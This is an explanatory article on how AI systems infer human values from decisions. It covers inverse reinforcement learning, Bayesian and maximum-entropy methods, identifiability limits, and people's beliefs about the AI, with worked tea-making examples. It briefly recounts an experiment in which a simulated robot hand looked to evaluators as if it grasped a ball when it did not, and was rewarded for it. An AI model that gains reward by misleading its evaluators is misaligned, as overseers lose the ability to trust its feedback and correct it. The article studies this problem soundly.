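# Inferring a person's values, and their model of the AI, from sequences of decisions

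## What must an AI model about a person in order to learn their values?

Value learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from the decisions they make, so that an AI can act for them without a full written statement of their wishes. The AI watches someone act, or takes instructions and ratings from them, and looks for a reward (a numerical score of outcomes) that would explain what they did. It then tries to bring about outcomes that score well. Inferring the reward is difficult because a person's decisions also depend on how they think the world works and, once an AI is helping them, on what they think of the AI.

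*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household AI whose owner asks it for a cup of tea. The kitchen cupboard has poor leaves at the bottom and good leaves that can only be reached with a ladder. The quickest plan uses the poor leaves, and whether that serves the owner depends on why they asked only for "tea". They may be happy with any tea. They may care a lot about quality but believe the cupboard holds only good leaves, so it never occurred to them to mention it. Or they may know about both kinds and assume the AI has watched them drink enough tea to know which they like. The request is the same in all three cases, but the quickest plan is right only in the first.

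Now suppose the owner also tells the AI to fetch the ladder, climb it and take the leaves from the top of the cupboard. The owner does not know that the AI cannot climb ladders. The directions are useless as a plan, but they are still quite good evidence of what the owner wants. Someone who tells an AI to climb a ladder presumably wants what is at the top, unless they think the bottom of the cupboard is empty.

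### Decisions over time

The usual way to write such situations down is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s (where the leaves, the ladder and the kettle are), a set of actions a, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state s′ after an action. It also has a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state, or with what probability. The action value Q is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes an action now and follows a given policy afterwards:

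Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of following that policy from the next state onward, and E averages over the next states that the dynamics allow. An optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q, where Q is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep acting optimally.

In an ordinary MDP the agent knows the reward. An AI that has to learn a person's values does not, so the reward gets an extra argument, R(s, a; θ). The reward parameter θ stands for the person's values. It might be one number, such as how much better the good leaves are than the poor ones, or a long list of weights. The AI starts with a prior P(θ), a probability for each candidate, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

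P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · P(θ)

The result is what this literature calls the AI's belief about θ. It is a probability distribution and need not be anything more.

Bayes' rule needs P(a | s, θ), the chance that a person with values θ would do what this person just did. Most Bayesian methods, as Hadfield-Menell notes in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), use the same model of choice, in which people mostly pick better actions and sometimes slip:

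P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 they choose at random, so their actions carry no information about their values. As β grows they choose the best action more often, and in the limit they always choose it, splitting their choices evenly if several actions tie for best. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, take the formula from psychology and econometrics, where it is a common case of the Luce choice rule. Few people defend it as a literal description. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call it false in practice but use it as an optimistic simplification, because they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad.

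An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on β. The AI watches the person make their own tea and considers whether they care about the leaves. Someone who cares gets a reward of 10 from good tea and 2 from poor tea, while someone who doesn't care gets 5 from either. Reaching for the near leaves yields poor tea at once. Fetching the ladder gives a reward of −1 and yields good tea one step later, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. For the person who cares, the ladder is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, compared with 2 for the near leaves. For the person who doesn't, it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 5.

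The AI starts with a 0.5 probability that the person cares, then sees them fetch the ladder. If it assumes β = 1, someone who cares would do this with probability 0.998 and someone who doesn't with probability 0.18, so its belief that the person cares rises to 0.85. If it assumes β = 0.1, its belief rises only to 0.58, because a person that erratic might fetch a ladder for no particular reason. If it assumes β = 5, its belief rises above 0.999. How much the AI learns from the same act therefore depends on how erratic it assumes the person is.

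Fetching a ladder takes effort and brings no immediate reward, so it makes sense only as part of a sequence. This is why these methods score actions by Q, which includes expected future reward, and not by immediate reward alone. Some actions also tell the AI nothing until it sees what follows. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and an AI build a shape out of blocks. Only the person knows the shape, and they don't mind where it stands. Laying a first block is the best opening for every candidate shape, so the AI learns nothing from it, however rational the person is.

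A longer record of a person's decisions helps only if the AI's model can represent what influences those decisions. Hadfield-Menell imagines someone who keeps to a weekly calorie budget. They usually order a rich coffee in the morning, but occasionally order a light one when they expect a large dinner. If a coffee-making AI's model leaves out the budget, the AI comes to treat the light orders as mistakes and makes rich coffee every day, a problem that more data makes worse.

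Another reason for a person to accept an early loss is to teach the AI their preferences. Hadfield-Menell's coffee drinker, using the machine for the first time, can order today's drink or spend five minutes describing their tastes. The description doesn't help today, and it leads to better coffee later only if the machine has not already learned those tastes. How much effort is worth spending therefore depends on what the AI believes, and an observer must account for this to interpret the person's choice.

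### Values, beliefs about the world, and a model of the AI

An AI that infers only θ has to attribute every odd action to strange values or to noise. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) offers another explanation. A person may choose almost perfectly given their beliefs about the dynamics, but those beliefs may be wrong. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so a driver may skid off an icy road without wanting to. In the formulas above, this means computing Q with the dynamics the person believes in, while the AI plans with the real ones.

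Beliefs about the current state matter in the same way. *MMToM-QA (2024)* tests this with questions about people looking for things around a home. A person about to open a container may want what is inside it, or may want something else that they wrongly expect to find there. If they walk past a container and keep searching without going back to check it, they probably don't think it holds what they want. Each question gives either the person's belief or their goal and tests for the other, because the action alone determines neither.

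Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others theory of mind. In its Bayesian form an observer infers both together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the calculation for goals. With θ in place of the goal, and for an observer who can see the states, it becomes

P(θ, b | s, a) ∝ P(θ) · P(b₀ | s₀) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, θ) · P(bₜ | sₜ)

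where bₜ is what the person believes at step t. Each action counts as evidence about values and beliefs at once, and P(bₜ | sₜ) says how the person's beliefs follow the true state. In its own computations the paper then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which removes the belief terms. That makes the sums far easier, but it also rules out the owner who is wrong about the cupboard.

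The ladder example changes quite a lot when the AI's model includes the person's belief again. Suppose the AI assumes that, whatever the person's values, there is an even chance they think the near leaves have run out. To someone who thinks this, reaching for those leaves would only delay the ladder by a step, so reaching is worth 0.9 times as much as fetching the ladder. With β = 1, a person with this belief fetches the ladder with probability 0.59 if they would drink anything, up from 0.18 without the belief, and with probability 0.69 if they care about quality. Averaged over both beliefs, the AI's confidence that the person cares about quality falls from 0.85 to 0.69. If the AI then saw the person glance at the near leaves and still go for the ladder, it would regain most of the lost confidence.

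The remaining unknown is the person's model of the AI, meaning what they believe it knows, can do, will do or has done. This model matters unless the AI only observes and the person doesn't know it is there. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives each party a model of the task, itself and the other, any of which may be wrong. The nesting could continue without end, for example to the person's beliefs about the AI's beliefs about the person's beliefs, but the paper leaves out the deeper levels on the grounds that people seldom reason that far in practice.

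### Four kinds of belief about the AI

A person can hold several kinds of beliefs about the AI, and a method that accounts for one kind may miss the others.

One thing an AI must model is what the person thinks it believes about them. For example, an owner may say only "tea" because they think the AI already knows their taste. Fisac and colleagues include this in the choice formula by making Q depend on the AI's current belief about θ as well as on the state, so an action can be worth taking because it corrects the AI. They assume that the person can compute the AI's belief or infer it from the AI's behavior, which is a strong assumption about a new user. They treat errors in the person's estimate as noise in the person's choices.

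A person's beliefs about what the AI can do are separate from their beliefs about what it knows. The owner with the ladder may be right about what the AI knows but wrong about what its legs can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent beliefs about the AI's abilities with a second planning model, which the person ascribes to the AI. Its actions and starting state can differ from the real ones.

A person can know exactly what an AI is capable of and still mispredict how it will respond to an instruction. For example, they might ask for tea and expect the good leaves, while the AI follows the shortest plan. To represent such predictions, *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) adds a planning function, which takes the person's model of the AI and a reward, and returns the policies the person thinks the AI might choose. These predictions also affect reinforcement learning from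 human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of an AI's behaviour and developers train the AI on their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one well away from it. Which clip of the car's driving a person ought to prefer depends on how well the car will drive after training, so their answer combines a judgement about the roads with a prediction about the car. That prediction covers both ability and conduct, and I doubt that a labeller would separate the two.

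Last, the AI must model what the person believes it has just done. If an owner praises a cup of tea made with poor leaves, thinking it was made with the good ones, the praise is accurate evidence of their values but misleading about that cup. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a similar mistake in an early experiment, where an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes thought the hand was around the ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose interpreting such feedback as a response to the event the person believed they saw. Lang and colleagues had earlier described that belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, given what the person observed. The 2025 paper replaces this with a shorter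 list of features the person thinks were present, which seems closer to how people think.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward an agent is pursuing, given its behaviour. A summary on LessWrong lists the motives, including that people and animals have no visible reward function, and that a learner who copies a task may do better by first working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for solving the problem. In that work, the observed agent acts optimally and has no helper to think about, so its values are the only unknown.

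*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the AI as a helper. It framed value alignment as a game in which the person and the AI share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Such games are now called assistance games. Human-aware planning began separately, with AI systems that explain themselves to people whose expectations they have violated. Mechergui and Sreedharan reversed this approach, using the mismatch to infer what the person had expected.

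The resulting framings differ mainly in which beliefs they allow to be wrong or unknown, and none covers all four kinds of belief about the AI.

| Framing | Source | Person's beliefs about the world | Person's model of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* | Correct | None |
| Inferred dynamics | Reddy and colleagues | Possibly wrong about the dynamics | None |
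| Assistance games | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Fisac and colleagues | Correct | What it believes about the person |
| Goal alignment | Mechergui and Sreedharan | Possibly wrong about the starting state | What it is able to do |
| Expectation alignment | Mechergui and Sreedharan | Possibly wrong about the dynamics | What it is able to do, and what it will do when given a reward |
| Belief-based preferences | Dandekar and colleagues | Not modelled separately | How well it will act after training |
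| Beliefs about behaviour | Lang and colleagues; Lang and Forré | Part of the belief about what happened | What it has just done |

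## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer values, and what does it assume?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first suppose that the AI knows the states, the actions, the dynamics, the discount factor and the person's whole optimal policy π, and lacks only the reward. In the simplest case the reward depends on the state alone. The policy is then optimal if, in every state s, no other action a leads on average to somewhere better:

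Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sums run over next states s′, and V is calculated for π. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition from the formula for Q. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the person does there, so it cancels out of the comparison. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the states' rewards. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the rewards that satisfy all of them are exactly those that would make π optimal.

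There are always many reward functions that fit the observed decisions. A reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, because someone who gains nothing from any state has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic for choosing one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a linear program that maximises the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over states, minus a penalty for large rewards. This is quick to compute, but people are sometimes nearly indifferent between actions, and then a large gap is wrong. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount a related objection, that often no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly best, because demonstrations are noisy and the model's features miss things the person cared about.

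### From one reward to a probability for each

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept every candidate reward and gave each a probability. They score an action by its optimal Q and assume that the person's policy does not change over time, which makes the actions independent pieces of evidence. The likelihood of a whole trajectory is then a product over steps:

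P(a₁ … aₙ | s₁ … sₙ, θ) = ∏ₜ exp(β · Q(sₜ, aₜ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β · Q(sₜ, a; θ))

The probability of the states themselves depends on the dynamics and is the same for every θ, so it cancels. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Suppose a person wants either A or B and repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. The first action is worth 2 to someone who wants A and 1 to someone who wants B, and the second is worth 1 and 2, respectively. The AI starts with even odds and assumes β = 1. Someone who wants A takes the first action with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.73, and someone who wants B takes it with probability 0.27. After seeing the first action once, the AI gives A a probability of 0.73. After seeing it again, the AI raises that probability to 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. With β = 3, the probability would reach 0.95 after the AI sees the first action once.

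Each time the person takes the first action, the odds on A go up by a factor of e^β, so one action at β = 3 is as much evidence as three at β = 1. An AI that assumes β = 3 for a person whose β is really 1 will be 95% sure after one action but right 73% of the time.

The AI can act on the posterior by averaging the reward over it and planning for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this gives the best expected result, because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected value under uncertainty equals its value under the expected reward. In the example, suppose the AI can choose between the same two actions and a compromise worth 1.8 under either goal. After one observation, the first action has an expected value of 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73, so the AI picks the compromise. After two observations, the first action's expected value rises to 1.88, so the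 AI picks that action. If the AI had assumed β = 3, it would have picked the first action after one observation.

That result applies to an AI that commits to one policy and learns nothing afterwards. An AI that can ask for more data, or that must avoid very bad outcomes, needs the rest of the posterior too. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the main uses of Bayesian IRL as requesting demonstrations where the uncertainty matters most and finding policies that are robust across the plausible rewards.

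Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward has its own optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards by moving between neighbouring candidates, and recompute the policy only when the old one stops being optimal. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators were simulated agents, one that had not quite finished learning and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the test provides little evidence about people. The paper also shows that Ng and Russell's method is Bayesian in a sense, because when the policy is optimal and fully known, it returns the most probable reward under a prior in which most states have rewards near zero.

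### Scoring whole paths

Scoring actions one at a time has an odd side effect. Imagine three equally good routes to a destination. One leaves by its own road at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. A person who chooses by Q is indifferent at the first junction and again at the second, so the routes get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue for scoring complete paths. When actions have certain outcomes, their model is

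P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) counts its features (miles of motorway, say, or left turns), θ holds a weight for each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good paths are now equally likely.

The formula comes from requiring the model to match the person's average feature counts. The reason for this requirement is that if reward is a weighted sum of features, two ways of behaving with the same average feature counts earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over paths match the person's averages, and Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the match requires. To fit the weights θ, the AI repeatedly computes how often its current model would visit each state, compares the resulting feature counts with the person's, and adjusts the weights by the difference.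 If the person uses more motorway than the model predicts, the AI raises the weight on motorway.

They tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model was given the start and end of each of 7,403 trips held back for testing, and its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that only minimised travel time. Rawat and Rust describe this as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, which is too generous because the model got at least 90% of the route right on only 53% of trips. The gain over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. It is also only a gain in predicting routes within the city that supplied the data, which a model can do well with the wrong weights.

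When actions have uncertain outcomes, a later version called maximum causal entropy IRL puts the person's future randomness into the value itself:

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a))

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the person may make a mistake now, but Q is calculated as if they will never make another, whereas here Q allows for variation in their later choices. Rawat and Rust point out that economists had the same formulas in the 1980s but interpreted them differently. In the economists' interpretation, the person always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer can't see some of the person's reasons. The formula is the same whether a choice is a mistake or was made for reasons the AI can't see, although the AI should perhaps correct the first and leave the second alone.

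### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The all-zero reward is easy to spot and exclude. Potential shaping is harder to deal with. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The person gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Every action value in state s falls by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. The Boltzmann probabilities do not change either, because they depend only on differences between action values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains.

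For the tea drinker who cares about quality, fetching the ladder has a reward of −1 and the tea, a step later, has a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9. If Φ is 5 in the state where the ladder is in place and 0 elsewhere, the reward for fetching the ladder becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for the tea becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The plan is still worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, the same as −1 + 0.9 × 10 under the original reward. The new reward implies that the person likes fetching ladders, and nothing they do in this kitchen can rule it out.

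The difference between the two rewards matters once the AI acts in a different environment. Suppose another kitchen has a broken ladder that gets anyone who uses it to the good leaves only one time in five, and otherwise leaves them with no tea. Under the true reward, fetching the ladder is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8, less than the 2 from the poor leaves. Under the second reward, it is worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 4.4, so the AI fetches the ladder.

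With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the person's choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, since the three in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour in one environment fixes the reward only up to such a potential, however much data the AI has. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards in situations the person never reaches can be anything. A similar problem arises with language models. In *IR³* (2026), which infers rewards from a model's responses, the reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. The inferred rewards therefore show which of two answers to the same question is better, and by how much, but not whether a good answer to one question matters more than a good answer to another.

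A perfectly rational person's choices leave even more about their values undetermined, because they show only which action is best. If the person errs at a known rate, their choices also show how much better that action is. In the two-goal example with β = 1, a person who takes the first action 73% of the time must value it about 1 more than the second, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If β is unknown, the size of this difference can't be determined, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour.

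One solution is to restrict the reward in advance. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. For example, readers of serial fiction can stop at any chapter, so an analyst may set the reward for stopping to zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks instead for rewards with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. Any such restriction assumes something about what the person values, and the reward can fit their behaviour perfectly even if that assumption is wrong. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but it amounts to claiming that the person values doing whatever they already do.

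### What other environments add

A better remedy is to observe the person in a different environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for people who choose by the causal-entropy formula, two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors in the same environment, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. For example, the kitchen with the broken ladder helps to tell the two rewards apart because, with β = 1, the tea drinker takes the poor leaves there 77% of the time, whereas the reward that favors the ladder predicts 8%.

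A second environment does not always help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) constructs two environments where rewards learned from unlimited feedback in the first can still fail in the second, while feedback in the second is enough for both. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the AI choose where to ask for demonstrations. The AI first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is least sure of. They prove that, after the first phase, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method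 needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person's β is known. If the person chooses worse than the model predicts, the error grows in proportion to the gap. Some error may also remain in environments unlike any of those available, however long the AI watches. A home AI cannot rearrange its owner's life to see how they respond, so the method is better suited to robotics labs and driving simulators.

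Other researchers accept the ambiguity and try to find all the rewards that fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data an AI needs to estimate this set. Their lower bound grows with the cube of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the task's length raises that minimum about eightfold. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the expert with several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they are, and keep the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. If these people together cover enough situations, the true best policy is close to optimal under all the remaining rewards, even if nobody came near it. Maximum-entropy and ranking methods can stay wrong by a fixed amount on such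 data, partly because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. However, the new method may discard the true reward if a stated limit is too strict, and it keeps the constant reward whatever the limits are.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

People also show what they want by comparing, correcting and interrupting. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options. The AI needs to know which options the person had, and which behaviour of its own each option stands for. They call the second part the grounding, ψ. The choice formula is then

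P(c | θ, C) ∝ exp(β · E[R(ψ(c); θ)])

where c is the option the person chose, C is the set, and R is the total reward of the behaviour.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Pushes the AI's arm | Every push they could have given | The AI's path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
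| Presses stop | Stop, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the path the AI was on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward or punish | What the AI did, or what the person had expected it to do |

The inference often depends heavily on what options the person had. Standing still is consistent with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the AI to stand still would have said so, and an AI can work this out by considering what else the person could have said.

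What an AI infers from a stop command depends on the grounding. Suppose the AI is about to make tea with the poor leaves, which is worth 2 to an owner who cares about quality and 5 to one who doesn't, and the owner presses stop. If stopping means no tea at all, worth 0, either owner would be acting against their interests, but the one who doesn't care would give up 5 rather than 2. With β = 1 and an even prior, the probability that the owner cares rises to 0.95. If the owner instead stops the AI to fetch the ladder themselves, fetching it is worth 8 to an owner who cares and 3.5 to one who doesn't, while the tea with poor leaves is still worth 2 and 5. The probability is then 0.85, the same as if the AI had watched the owner fetch the ladder.

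If different kinds of feedback are independent given θ, the AI can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons were most informative later. However, the options a person was choosing between are usually implicit, so the AI has to guess them. For example, if it counts every uninterrupted minute as a decision not to press stop, it will mistake an owner who has left the room for a satisfied one.

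### What the person has to be like

In their standard form, these methods make four assumptions about the person:

- They act as if alone. Their actions aim at a good outcome and not at informing the AI. Ramachandran and Amir's fixed policy rules out a person who demonstrates more slowly once the AI seems confused, and in a shared task the assumption limits what a literal AI can learn.
- They know θ. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude people who are still exploring. Someone who tries a different tea each day to find out which they like looks, to this model, like someone who doesn't mind.
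- They know the true dynamics. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust note that methods which never estimate the dynamics still rely on it. The inference can run the other way if the reward is known. Researchers have inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win the game.
- They err only at random. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, each slip is independent of the last, and β is known. A person who forgets the top shelf every morning makes the same mistake each time, and the AI counts it as a taste for poor tea. With a wrong model of the person, Jeon and colleagues warn, an AI may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

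## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

An AI that expects only random errors cannot tell someone who prefers the worse tea from someone who forgets every morning that the better tea is on the top shelf. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they make decisions, so the AI cannot solve this problem just by inferring the two together from behaviour. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

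### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases. The AI fully knows the environment and the person's policy π, which is the best evidence it could have, so it can already predict everything the person will do. It still has to find the pair (p, R) behind the policy, and the only constraint is that p(R) = π.

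Any reward function satisfies this constraint with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Three pairs show how bad the problem is:

- A rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. This person wants to do exactly what they do.
- An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with the same reward multiplied by −1. This person hates what they do and does it for that reason.
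- An indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts by reflex.

All three predict that the tea drinker will take the poor leaves tomorrow, and so does the sensible explanation that they keep forgetting the top shelf. Watching them in another kitchen can often resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it may not help here, because a reflex can account for their choices in any number of kitchens.

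The AI also cannot choose a policy that guarantees low regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

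Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the three odd pairs, although it usually keeps similar results in machine learning from mattering. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying p to R in any pair that fits produces the policy π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A program that already contains π needs only a line or two more to build any of the three odd pairs, so they are hardly more complex than π and are among the simplest explanations available.

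The true pair is probably more complex, because it specifies which acts are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim of greater complexity as a conjecture, noting that views of what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual over time, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from errors.

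Their conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the true pair (p, R) were the simplest. Let −p be a planner that flips the sign of any reward before applying p. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy, and its program is only a couple of minus signs longer. If an AI gave R and −R equal weight and averaged them, as Bayesian IRL averages its candidate rewards, it would value every outcome at zero.

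Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to help much. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language the true pair is the shortest, but choosing that language requires already knowing the true pair. Counting running time as well as length leaves the odd pairs nearly as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three odd pairs, but a hybrid that treats the person as a reflex machine in half the states and a perfect planner in the rest can still pass.

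### Assumptions that could separate them

People often agree about which of each other's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would also need some of these assumptions to tell a person's values from their mistakes.

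One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice's cards lose only to four tens. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confident manner. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see her reasoning could conclude that she wanted the money if she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above a half. If she estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called because they were below a half, she wanted him to win. Her reasoning is evidence that her policy does not contain, but someone still has to decide which activity in her brain is an estimate of her chances. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would be easier, but it also relies on a normative assumption, that she acts sensibly when the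 situation is clear.

Psychology can supply more specific assumptions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Its model simplifies each feature of a patient, then combines the results into a choice. For example, it can represent someone who considers whether a patient has dependants but not how many. It predicts choices at least as well as earlier models and is easier to inspect. However, these are single choices between pairs rather than sequences of decisions, and accurate predictions do not show whether someone ignores the number of dependants as a shortcut or because of a moral view.

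Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would restrict the planners an AI has to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the idea assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

Varied data can help under some assumptions. If a person has the same biases in many tasks, an AI can look for one planner that explains their decisions in all of them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

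The theorem therefore rules out learning values without assumptions about how people choose. Practical methods all make such assumptions, so the important question is how wrong those assumptions can be before the learned values become useless.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine when an AI that uses one of the three standard models of a person can safely act on the reward it learns, even if that model is wrong. They assume that the AI has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model were right. Their weaker test of safety is whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. The stricter test is whether it also ranks all other policies in the same order, which matters if the AI cannot carry out the best policy and must choose among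 the rest.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, as long as the best actions are the most frequent in every state | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model does well on the weaker test because the AI learns to treat the most frequent action in each state as the best one. The person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the person chooses the right action more often than any particular wrong one. The forgetful tea drinker doesn't meet this condition, because their most frequent action is the mistake. A wrong β can make an AI far too confident after one or two observations, but with unlimited data it only stretches or shrinks the learned reward,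 which doesn't change the ranking.

All three models can lead the AI to infer the wrong values if it assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics. For the tea drinker who cares about quality, with γ = 0.9, fetching the ladder is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An AI that assumes γ = 0.91 could learn a reward of −902 for fetching the ladder and 1,000 for good tea, which also gives −902 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 8. This reward function fits the person's behaviour. But if the AI then plans with the correct γ of 0.9, it values fetching the ladder at −902 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −2, which is less than the 2 from the poor leaves, so it makes poor tea.

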